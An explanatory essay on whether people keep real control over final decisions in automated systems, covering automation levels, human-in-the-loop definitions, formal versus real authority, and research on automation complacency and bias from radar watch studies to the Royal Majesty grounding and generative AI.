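# Human control over final decisions in automated systems, and automation complacency

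## What it means to control a final decision

Many organisations let software do most of the work leading up to a decision but have a person make the decision itself. Engineers, psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied this arrangement, often to find out how much control the person really has. A final decision is the choice that commits a person or an organisation to an action once the options have been gathered and compared. Execution covers the steps that carry out that choice, including the many small choices along the way.

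Suppose a bakery asks a bank for £18,000 to replace an oven. Software collects the owner's bank statements and credit record, estimates a 3 percent chance of default, ranks the application ninth among that day's forty and recommends approval. A credit officer reads the summary screen for half a minute and clicks "approve", and the money leaves the bank that afternoon. Under the bank's rules, the officer made the decision. But the officer saw only what the software had selected, and had accepted its previous two hundred recommendations. One could also attribute the decision to the bank's risk committee, which a year earlier had set the software to recommend every applicant with an estimated chance of default below 5 percent.

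### The retention claim

The retention claim is that humans will keep control over final decisions longer than over any other part of the work. On this view, machines will take over gathering information, analyzing it and carrying out decisions, while people continue to make the final decisions.

People who say that humans will keep control of final decisions can mean three things. Some are predicting what will happen. Others are making a safety argument, that a person at the point of decision will catch the machine's mistakes. Others are stating a rule, that certain choices ought to belong to people even where a machine would choose just as well. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes American officials on each. Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief AI officer, addressed the prediction in 2024 when he asked whether there would always be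 a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, came closer to the safety argument when she described human involvement as a way to keep AI in line with the agency's mission and the law. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy stated the rule in 2020, when he told senators that machines should take over what they can do at speed, but that in some areas "we humans have to be the ones ethically, morally making those decisions".

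Different evidence bears on each reading. If banks stop asking loan officers to click to approve loans, the forecast is wrong for lending. If officers keep clicking for another thirty years but never stop a bad loan, the forecast is right but the safety argument is wrong. The rule could still be defended in either case, on the grounds that borrowers are owed a human judgement regardless of default rates.

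### Four stages and ten levels

The idea that judgement is the human part of the work dates back at least to 1951, when a list edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts credited people with judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines with speed, force and routine. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) reports the criticism that such lists are too general to guide design, then describes a more detailed scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

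Aircraft show how uneven the result can be. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once, but the warning system holds back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, because too many alarms at the wrong moment can cause trouble. The machine therefore both gathers and filters the information. The collision-avoidance system also chooses the manoeuvre. It calls out "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots are supposed to start climbing within five seconds. They must carry out the manoeuvre themselves because the system has no link to the flight controls. At the bank, by contrast, a person makes the choice, at least on paper, and the software pays out the money.

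A correct final decision can still fail in execution. Inagaki describes the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its pilots responded immediately to a terrain warning but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that retracting it automatically could have prevented the crash.

Engineers use an older scale to describe how far a stage is automated. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels from a simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, and adds what each would mean for the bakery.

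| Level | What the computer does | The bakery's loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the statements and works out the terms |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The officer sees every loan the bank could offer |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The officer sees three suitable loans |
| 4 | Suggests one | The officer sees one loan and arranges it by hand |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The software pays when the officer clicks |
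| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software pays at five o'clock unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer gets a notice of payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The officer hears only of payments the software classes as unusual |
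| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The officer has no part in it |

At level 6 the person no longer approves decisions and can only veto them, so a loan goes through if the officer does nothing, whereas up to level 5 it would be blocked. From level 7 upwards the person cannot veto either. The difference between levels 5 and 6 can be very small in practice, though it looks large in a rulebook, because an officer who approves everything by reflex at level 5 sends out the same loans as an officer who is away from the desk at level 6.

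Different stages of the same job can also be automated at different levels, which a job description doesn't show. At the bank, choosing is automated at level 5, but gathering may well be at level 8 if the software discards some records as irrelevant and shows which ones only when somebody asks. The officer then approves each loan using records that the software selected without anyone's approval.

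Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale because it treats automation and human control as opposite ends of one line. He separates them into two dimensions and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For instance, the bank could keep all of its automatic calculation and let the officer correct the income figure, watch the risk estimate change and alter the terms. That officer would have more control than the officer at level 5.

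### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses broader categories than the ten-level scale. DiNapoli finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. Later writers added a middle category, "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without approval or supervision. On the ten-level scale, the officer is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

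Human Rights Watch applied these terms to weapons in 2012. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. This qualification also applies to automated systems well beyond weapons.

DiNapoli would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether, partly because which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver using it is in the loop if the loop is the driving of the car, since the driver steers and switches the system on and off. If the loop is only the control of speed and distance, the driver is on it, watching. Similarly, the bank's officer is in the loop for a single application but has little part in the lending policy as a whole. At that level, the risk committee that set the 5 percent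 cut-off is what specialists call the human in command, meaning the people who determine how the system works in general.

DiNapoli's other complaint is that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to set one, using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute. They model the machine as a program that can pause, put a question to a person and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine with no result does not count. They then classify set-ups by their real questions:

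- If there are none, the person is *trivially monitoring*. The program computes the same function of its inputs whoever sits at the desk, and the person can only halt it.
- If there is exactly one, and the program stops as soon as it has the answer, the person performs an *endpoint action*. (The corresponding mathematical term is a many-one reduction.)
- If there are more, with no need for a limit fixed in advance, the set-up is an *involved interaction*, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

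Their example is a route planner. It can offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start on where and when to travel. At the bank, the type of control depends on what the officer can do with the system. An officer who can only approve a loan or send the file back unanswered is trivially monitoring. An officer who can also decline the loan or offer less performs an endpoint action. An officer who asks about the oven, corrects the income figure and reruns the estimate is in an involved interaction. All three would appear in the bank's documents as a human in the loop.

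Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because every real question a person asks reveals a little of what the machine is doing. But they add that the more often person and machine pass work back and forth, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for the outcome. Their argument is theoretical and covers what a set-up makes possible, not whether a tired officer with forty files will use the extra controls.

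### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied this problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may control the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

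Their model explains why a sensible superior would do this. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by spending more effort. A superior who has learned the values picks her own favourite. A superior who has not learned them accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice might land on a disastrous project, while the subordinate's favourite is worth something to her too. Her expected payoff is

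*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term is the rubber stamp. It comes into play with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in those cases the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority.

Here the officer is the superior and the software is the subordinate. If the officer properly examines one application in ten, and the software produces a usable recommendation 95 percent of the time, the software has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of the applications. Under the rules the officer decides every application, but the officer has real authority over only the one in ten they properly examine.

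The formula also gives the value of checking. For a small increase in *E*, the superior gains *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit, not counting the effort itself. That is 75 percent of *B* when *e* and *α* are both 0.5, and just under 10 percent when both are 0.95. The better the recommendations, and the closer they come to what the superior wants, the less she gains from checking them. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates, and a credit officer with forty files a day faces both.

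The model applies only partly to scoring software. The subordinate in the model has his own interests and works harder when the boss is unlikely to overrule him, which is the main benefit of giving up control. Software has no such motive. But it is still true that whoever knows the case controls the outcome, and signing the decision does not give a person that knowledge.

Knowledge may not be enough either. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, points out that operators may not override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be correct. An officer who rejects the bakery against the software's advice has to explain that decision if the bakery thrives with a rival bank's money, while an officer who follows the advice and makes a bad loan can blame the software.

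### Complacency and bias

The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model correctly weighs the effort of checking against the benefit, but real people can misjudge it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has been reliable, and so missing its failures. Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied both in experiments, and the two are easy to confuse.

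Suppose that after two hundred sound recommendations the officer no longer opens the bank statements. A fault in the data feed then doubles every applicant's income, and the officer approves the bakery's loan without noticing. This is complacency, because the officer never saw the contrary evidence. It would be automation bias if the officer saw that evidence but gave more weight to the software's figure. For example, the officer might open the statements, see that the bakery's takings have halved since the spring, and approve the loan anyway because the screen shows a 3 percent risk.

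Automation bias and complacency overlap when a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. An officer who takes the absence of a fraud warning as proof that there is no fraud is trusting the software too much and probably checking too little. The distinction still affects how a bank should respond. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence level for each output and explain how it was produced. This could help an officer who weighs the evidence badly, but it will do little for one who has stopped reading the screen.

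The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though a person took the last step. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a system is automated whenever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build in oversight accordingly.

Chiodo and colleagues cite a set of conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. A bank can grant the power to intervene by adding a line to its rulebook and a "decline" button to the system. But understanding takes training and time with each file, and the overseer must still have the self-control to use their own judgement after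 two hundred applications in which checking made no difference.

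## From operating machines to monitoring them: the discovery of automation complacency, 1948 to 2014

A credit officer who has to stay alert through forty files a day faces a problem that psychologists first studied in radar operators. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an operator could search a radar screen for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he described in 1948, in which people watched a single black pointer on a blank white dial for two hours. The pointer moved one small step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key.

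The double jumps were equally easy to see throughout the watch, but the watchers missed about 16 percent of them in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. After that, the figure rose only slightly.

Grier (2003) favours the explanation that keeping up attention is hard work and wears people out, over the theory that people with nothing to do get bored and drowsy. People who do these tasks report worse moods, restlessness, fatigue and headaches as the watch goes on. If Grier is right, a tired watcher who is told to concentrate harder has to draw on the same capacity that the task is using up.

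Three years after Mackworth's paper, Paul Fitts's list compared people and machines as candidates for the work of air traffic control. It rated people better at judgement, improvising and detecting very faint lights and sounds, and machines better at routine work, calculation and doing many things at once. An engineer who followed the list would automate the routine work and leave the final decision to a person, much as the retention claim predicts.

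But the list compared abilities. Mackworth's watchers could all see a double jump, but he had shown that people may not be able to keep using such an ability for two hours. The list also did little to show what would happen to a person's judgement once a machine took over the routine work that used to exercise it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, automatic control had taken over much of the routine work in process plants, and operators monitored the controls and stepped in when they failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this division of labour gives people the hardest part of the job and deprives them of the practice they need to do it.

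The argument begins with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, which can be a major source of trouble in a plant. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call somebody more experienced.

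Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

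Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which a classroom course can't replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have had those skills.

Even an operator who remembers how the plant works needs to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency does not have that time and must act on whatever they can pick up in the first moments.

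Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an alarm, rather than the operator, must watch for trouble, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

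Bainbridge's most serious objection, which applies directly to final decisions, was that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

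One way around this is to have the computer make decisions using methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if better methods exist, but that gives up some of the benefit of automation. Bainbridge also described a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She noted the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

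Most of this is reasoning from a modest amount of evidence, and the claim that monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes beyond that evidence. Mackworth's watchers declined seriously, but they still caught more than 70 percent of the double jumps in their last half-hour. Her point about skill does not depend on monitoring being impossible, because even a perfectly attentive operator would be out of practice.

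Bainbridge predicted that people would always remain substantially involved, partly because some tasks cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without people in them. This is a version of the retention claim, but it does not imply that the people who remain will be good at catching errors.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Pilots and accident investigators were already using the word "complacency" when Bainbridge wrote, but they had no measurement of it. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures.

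Their volunteers worked in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system normally corrected gauge faults, but when it failed to, the volunteer was supposed to notice and press a key. For some volunteers it corrected the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For others it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

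After about 20 minutes, the groups performed very differently. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught roughly four-fifths. The automation's consistency therefore seemed to make people less watchful. They could not reasonably have thought it infallible, since even the better version missed one fault in eight.

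A further test removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving people only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This sets complacency apart from the decline that Mackworth measured. His watchers had nothing to do but look for a rare and slight signal, and they still got worse at it over two hours. The volunteers in the flight simulation had other work, and they shifted their attention to it from a task that the automation seemed to be handling. Most people who supervise automation at work are in the same position as these volunteers, because an employer who automates a task usually gives the person something else to do.

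An automated aid can mislead people by giving bad advice as well as by missing a failure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, and everyone could see them.

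Students who had the computer responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the instruments responded to 97 percent of the same events. Psychologists call missing an event because the computer didn't flag it an error of omission. When the instruments plainly contradicted the computer's recommendation, students still followed the recommendation in about 65 percent of cases, which is an error of commission.

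These were students with brief training and nothing at stake. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, chiefly when other tasks competed for attention. Simple practice did not remove it. They also found that automation bias affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

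That conclusion is a little too sweeping about training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because people who have learned to distrust advice can check the advice they see, but nothing on the screen prompts them to check when the computer has missed a problem. Crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error, which is a concern for any organisation that relies on a second person's sign-off to catch mistakes.

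Parasuraman and Manzey also thought that complacency and automation bias had more in common than their separate histories suggested, with attention central to both. People may fail to look at the instrument that would expose an error, or look at it without taking in what it shows. An officer who opens the bakery's bank statements may therefore not have checked them, and a log of opened files would not show whether the officer had. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply this work to medicine. They describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and say experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

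### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

People miss failures in controlled simulator studies, and the trained crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* missed one at sea for a day and a half. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

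The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Safety Recommendation* (1997) traces the cause to the antenna cable of the ship's satellite positioning receiver, which disconnected about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, a method of estimating position from a ship's speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it steered by the estimated position and stopped correcting for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that fail obviously, but the display still showed the *Royal Majesty* on its planned track.

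The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how, over 34 hours, officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour and the master called or visited the bridge several times in each watch. But the hourly positions and the position on the radar's map display both came from the satellite receiver, so when the master compared the display with the chart, he was checking the receiver against itself.

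The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system that was accurate in those waters. The officers treated it as a backup in case the satellite receiver broke down. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, since within two hours it passed a buoy about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes it was supposed to be entering.

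He took that buoy for the one at the entrance to the lanes. It had appeared on the radar when and where he expected the entrance buoy, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The master telephoned to ask whether he had seen the entrance buoy. He replied that the ship had passed it, and neither man mentioned whether anyone had identified it.

The second officer took over the watch at 20:00. He did not see the next buoy and did not report this, as the master's standing orders required. When the master asked, he said he had seen it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Earlier he had reduced the range of the one radar in use from 12 miles to 6, and the NTSB found that the longer setting would have shown him Nantucket Island.

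Both complacency and automation bias seem to have been involved. For most of the voyage the officers hardly checked the receiver against any independent source. Later the second officer gave the display more weight than contrary evidence from his own lookouts. The investigators named overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, alongside poor training, deficiencies in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's own inaction. The owner had not bought the manufacturer's training courses. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals and watching colleagues use it when it was working, and the officers did not know that the receiver had a dead-reckoning mode. Complacency also does not explain why the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

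Alberdi (2009) warns against the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the person's attitude. That makes more training or stricter procedures look like the remedy, even though several different mechanisms can lead to the same missed alarm. On the *Royal Majesty*, a loud and lasting alarm when the receiver lost its signal might have helped more than a better attitude on the bridge.

### When the machine also chooses

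The receiver supplied information, and the autopilot acted on it. Other systems recommend an action or select one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This division allowed researchers to ask whether people cope worse with failures at some stages than at others.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage or extended to a later stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A result of +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it worsened with every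 increase.

People performed better with more automation while it worked, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on, although results varied between experiments.

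The effect was far stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from helping a person analyse a situation to choosing the action for them. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps a person informed in a way that watching somebody else's choice does not. If they are right, the final decision is a particularly bad thing to automate when a person must still be able to take over. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters.

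The figure of −0.90 deserves caution, though. Their list of individual results implies that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is an average of two numbers. A rank correlation also can't show how far performance fell. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. And the breakdowns were sudden and complete, so people knew they had to take over, whereas the receiver on the *Royal Majesty* kept giving plausible positions.

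Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection, doubting that results of this kind can predict how people will perform in a real control room. In their view, simple and complex systems differ in kind, and a complex system's behaviour emerges from so many interactions that designers would do better to study it directly and draw their principles from that. This is a fair criticism of using a chart to choose the right level of automation. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the underlying problem exists, because Bainbridge derived much the same problem from industrial plants by a different route.

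### When rare checking makes sense

All of this research treats a missed failure as evidence that the person was checking too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged that assumption in 2000. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all constantly, and should look less often at the ones that seldom go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures because they are looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

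A simple rule gives a rough standard for a single check. It is worth making if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the automated system has made an error, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, *c* is the chance that the check catches it, and *k* is the cost of the check.

Suppose software pays a company's bills and gets one payment in a thousand wrong. A wrong payment loses $1,000, and a clerk who checks a payment has an even chance of spotting an error. The expected benefit of a check is 0.001 × $1,000 × 0.5, or $0.50, which pays for one minute of the clerk's time at $30 an hour. Spending five minutes on each payment would therefore waste the company's money, and it is sensible for the clerk to let most payments through. If an error would lose $1 million instead, the expected benefit of the same check would be $500, enough to pay for more than 16 hours of the clerk's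 time.

The same reasoning shows that outcomes can improve even when the person monitoring gets worse. Suppose the company's old software made 10 errors a year and the clerk caught 90 percent of them, so one got through. The new software makes one error a year. The clerk, who has lost the habit of checking, catches only 30 percent, so on average 0.7 errors get through. By the standards of the 1993 experiment, the clerk has become badly complacent. The company is still better off, provided each error costs the same as before.

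That condition may well fail, because automation usually handles the ordinary cases first and leaves the unusual ones. If the remaining errors cost on average 43 percent more than the old ones, the company loses more than it used to, despite having fewer errors. In an extreme case, where an old error cost $1,000 and a new one costs $1 million, the expected loss rises from $1,000 a year to $700,000. A clerk who still caught 90 percent of errors would reduce it to $100,000.

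The rule also assumes that the person knows *p*, which they have to learn from experience. Suppose a credit officer has seen two hundred recommendations, all of them sound. If the software makes one error in a thousand, the chance of seeing no errors in two hundred cases is 82 percent. If it makes one in a hundred, the chance is still 13 percent. Two hundred cases without an error therefore rule out error rates above about 1.5 percent with reasonable confidence, but they can't distinguish among lower rates, and the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent matters a great deal when an error is very serious. Experience can justify less checking when errors are minor and frequent enough to learn from, but it is a poor guide to rare, disastrous ones.

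Bainbridge's argument about skill applies to *c*. A clerk who seldom checks payments gets worse at it, so each check catches less and it becomes rational to check even less often. Each step can be sensible for the clerk and still leave the company with nobody who can recognise a bad payment. The formula also compares the company's loss with the cost of checking, but the clerk bears the effort of the check and usually only a small part of the loss.

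*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the kind of test that Moray and Inagaki called for. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and compares earlier data with that standard. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less efficient. Given the costs assumed in the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, which the simple rule for a single check would not predict.

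The 1993 result still shows that people missed failures, but the explanation for it is less certain. Moray and Inagaki have a strong case that some of what researchers called complacency was a reasonable use of attention. Their case is much weaker for the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers could have compared two receivers in about a minute and a ship with 1,509 people aboard was at risk.

### Handing the task back

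Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. She added that anyone who found this laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. Engineers had a related idea called adaptive automation, in which a task passes back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, such as pilots' complacency and the loss of their ability to return to manual control.

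Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a simple version in 1996, using nearly the same flight simulation as before. Volunteers steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while automation handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, then returned them to automation. In a second group, only volunteers whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The gauges stayed automated throughout for the remaining volunteers.

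Everyone had been poor at catching the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), which simulates human performance with a network of simple connected units, treats the effect of intermittently returning control as one of the findings that a theory of complacency has to explain.

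The improvement lasted for at least part of the remaining 40 minutes, but the experiment could not show what would happen over months. While a person does the work for those ten minutes, the company also loses whatever the automation does better. And handing work back is useful only for tasks that a person can still do. A bank could have its credit officer assess every twentieth application before seeing the software's recommendation, which would keep the officer in practice and show the bank how well the officer judges unaided. The bank could not do this if the software weighed more factors than any officer could, the situation that Bainbridge called impossible.

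Most of these experiments used automation that followed fixed rules, whereas current AI systems produce text and judgements on almost any subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with these newer systems, including in medical diagnosis, and that the evidence for it in work with generative AI has grown since early 2025. They also cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in what they wrote and in what they believed.

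The largest experiment they describe had 2,784 participants, who labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Moray and Inagaki could explain the effect of effort, since a higher *k* makes fewer corrections worthwhile. The effect of attitude is harder for them to explain. A favourable attitude might reflect a considered estimate of how often AI is wrong, but a general liking for the technology is very weak evidence that a particular suggestion is right.

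Bengio and colleagues report that the size and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Long-term evidence is scarce, although one study they cite found that doctors were worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. One remedy under discussion is "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. These drills partly resemble Bainbridge's spell of hands-on control, and they face the same resistance, because people often delegate work to AI for convenience and lose some of that convenience when a rule makes them do the work themselves.

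## Why people want to feel in control, and when the feeling misleads: research since 1975

People hand work to machines because it is convenient, but many still want a say in the result. Wanting control is easily confused with feeling in control or having it. A credit officer who would object if the bank removed the "approve" button wants control. An officer who believes they choose which businesses get loans feels in control. But an officer has control only if judging differently would change which businesses get loans.

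An officer who approves everything by reflex may feel in control despite having almost none. If an officer is overworked, they might gladly give up control even when their judgement does change the outcome. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give an everyday example of wanting control without having it. Someone who is late for a meeting repeatedly presses the "door close" button in a lift, even though they know it does nothing.

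### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer named this mistaken feeling the "illusion of control" and defined it as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that people would become overconfident in a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as a competitor, familiar materials, active involvement or a choice to make.

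Her best-known experiment was a lottery among office workers. Each ticket cost $1 and was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter gave 26 others cards that matched ones already chosen. Just before the draw, everyone could name a price for selling their ticket back. The people who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing a card did not improve its chance of winning.

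In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over successive days and others learned them all at once. She then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers over several days, 64 percent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

A high asking price does not prove that the seller expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who chose a card may have liked the player on it, or feared they would regret selling it if it won.

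Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In 1995, Kühberger and three colleagues tried to replicate Langer's result and a related one in four experiments, none of which succeeded, according to the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Clark and Wohl describe similar difficulties for Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec, which used coin tosses and dice.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In one, 794 people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if a computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the non-choosers at 5.45. In another, 399 people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number. Choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average. Choosing did raise people's confidence when it improved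 their chances, so the measures could detect a difference.

In some later experiments, where a prize was in one of several boxes, a minority of choosers did rate their own box as more likely to win. The researchers asked for ratings before and after the choice and found that these people had already favoured the box before they chose it. Such preferences could mislead an experimenter. Suppose 30 of every 100 people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 take the middle ticket and report a good chance of winning. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 get it. The choosers are more confident as a group, even though choosing has not changed anyone's mind.

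Clark and Wohl accept this result but think much of Langer's idea still holds. Real lottery players pick family birthdays because they already believe those numbers are special, and choosing their numbers lets them act on that belief. Gamblers also feel strongly in control when they use the "stop" button on some slot machines, though the machine determines the result when the reels start to spin. In a medical experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. They panicked less if they had a dial that they believed could reduce the gas, even though the dial did nothing.

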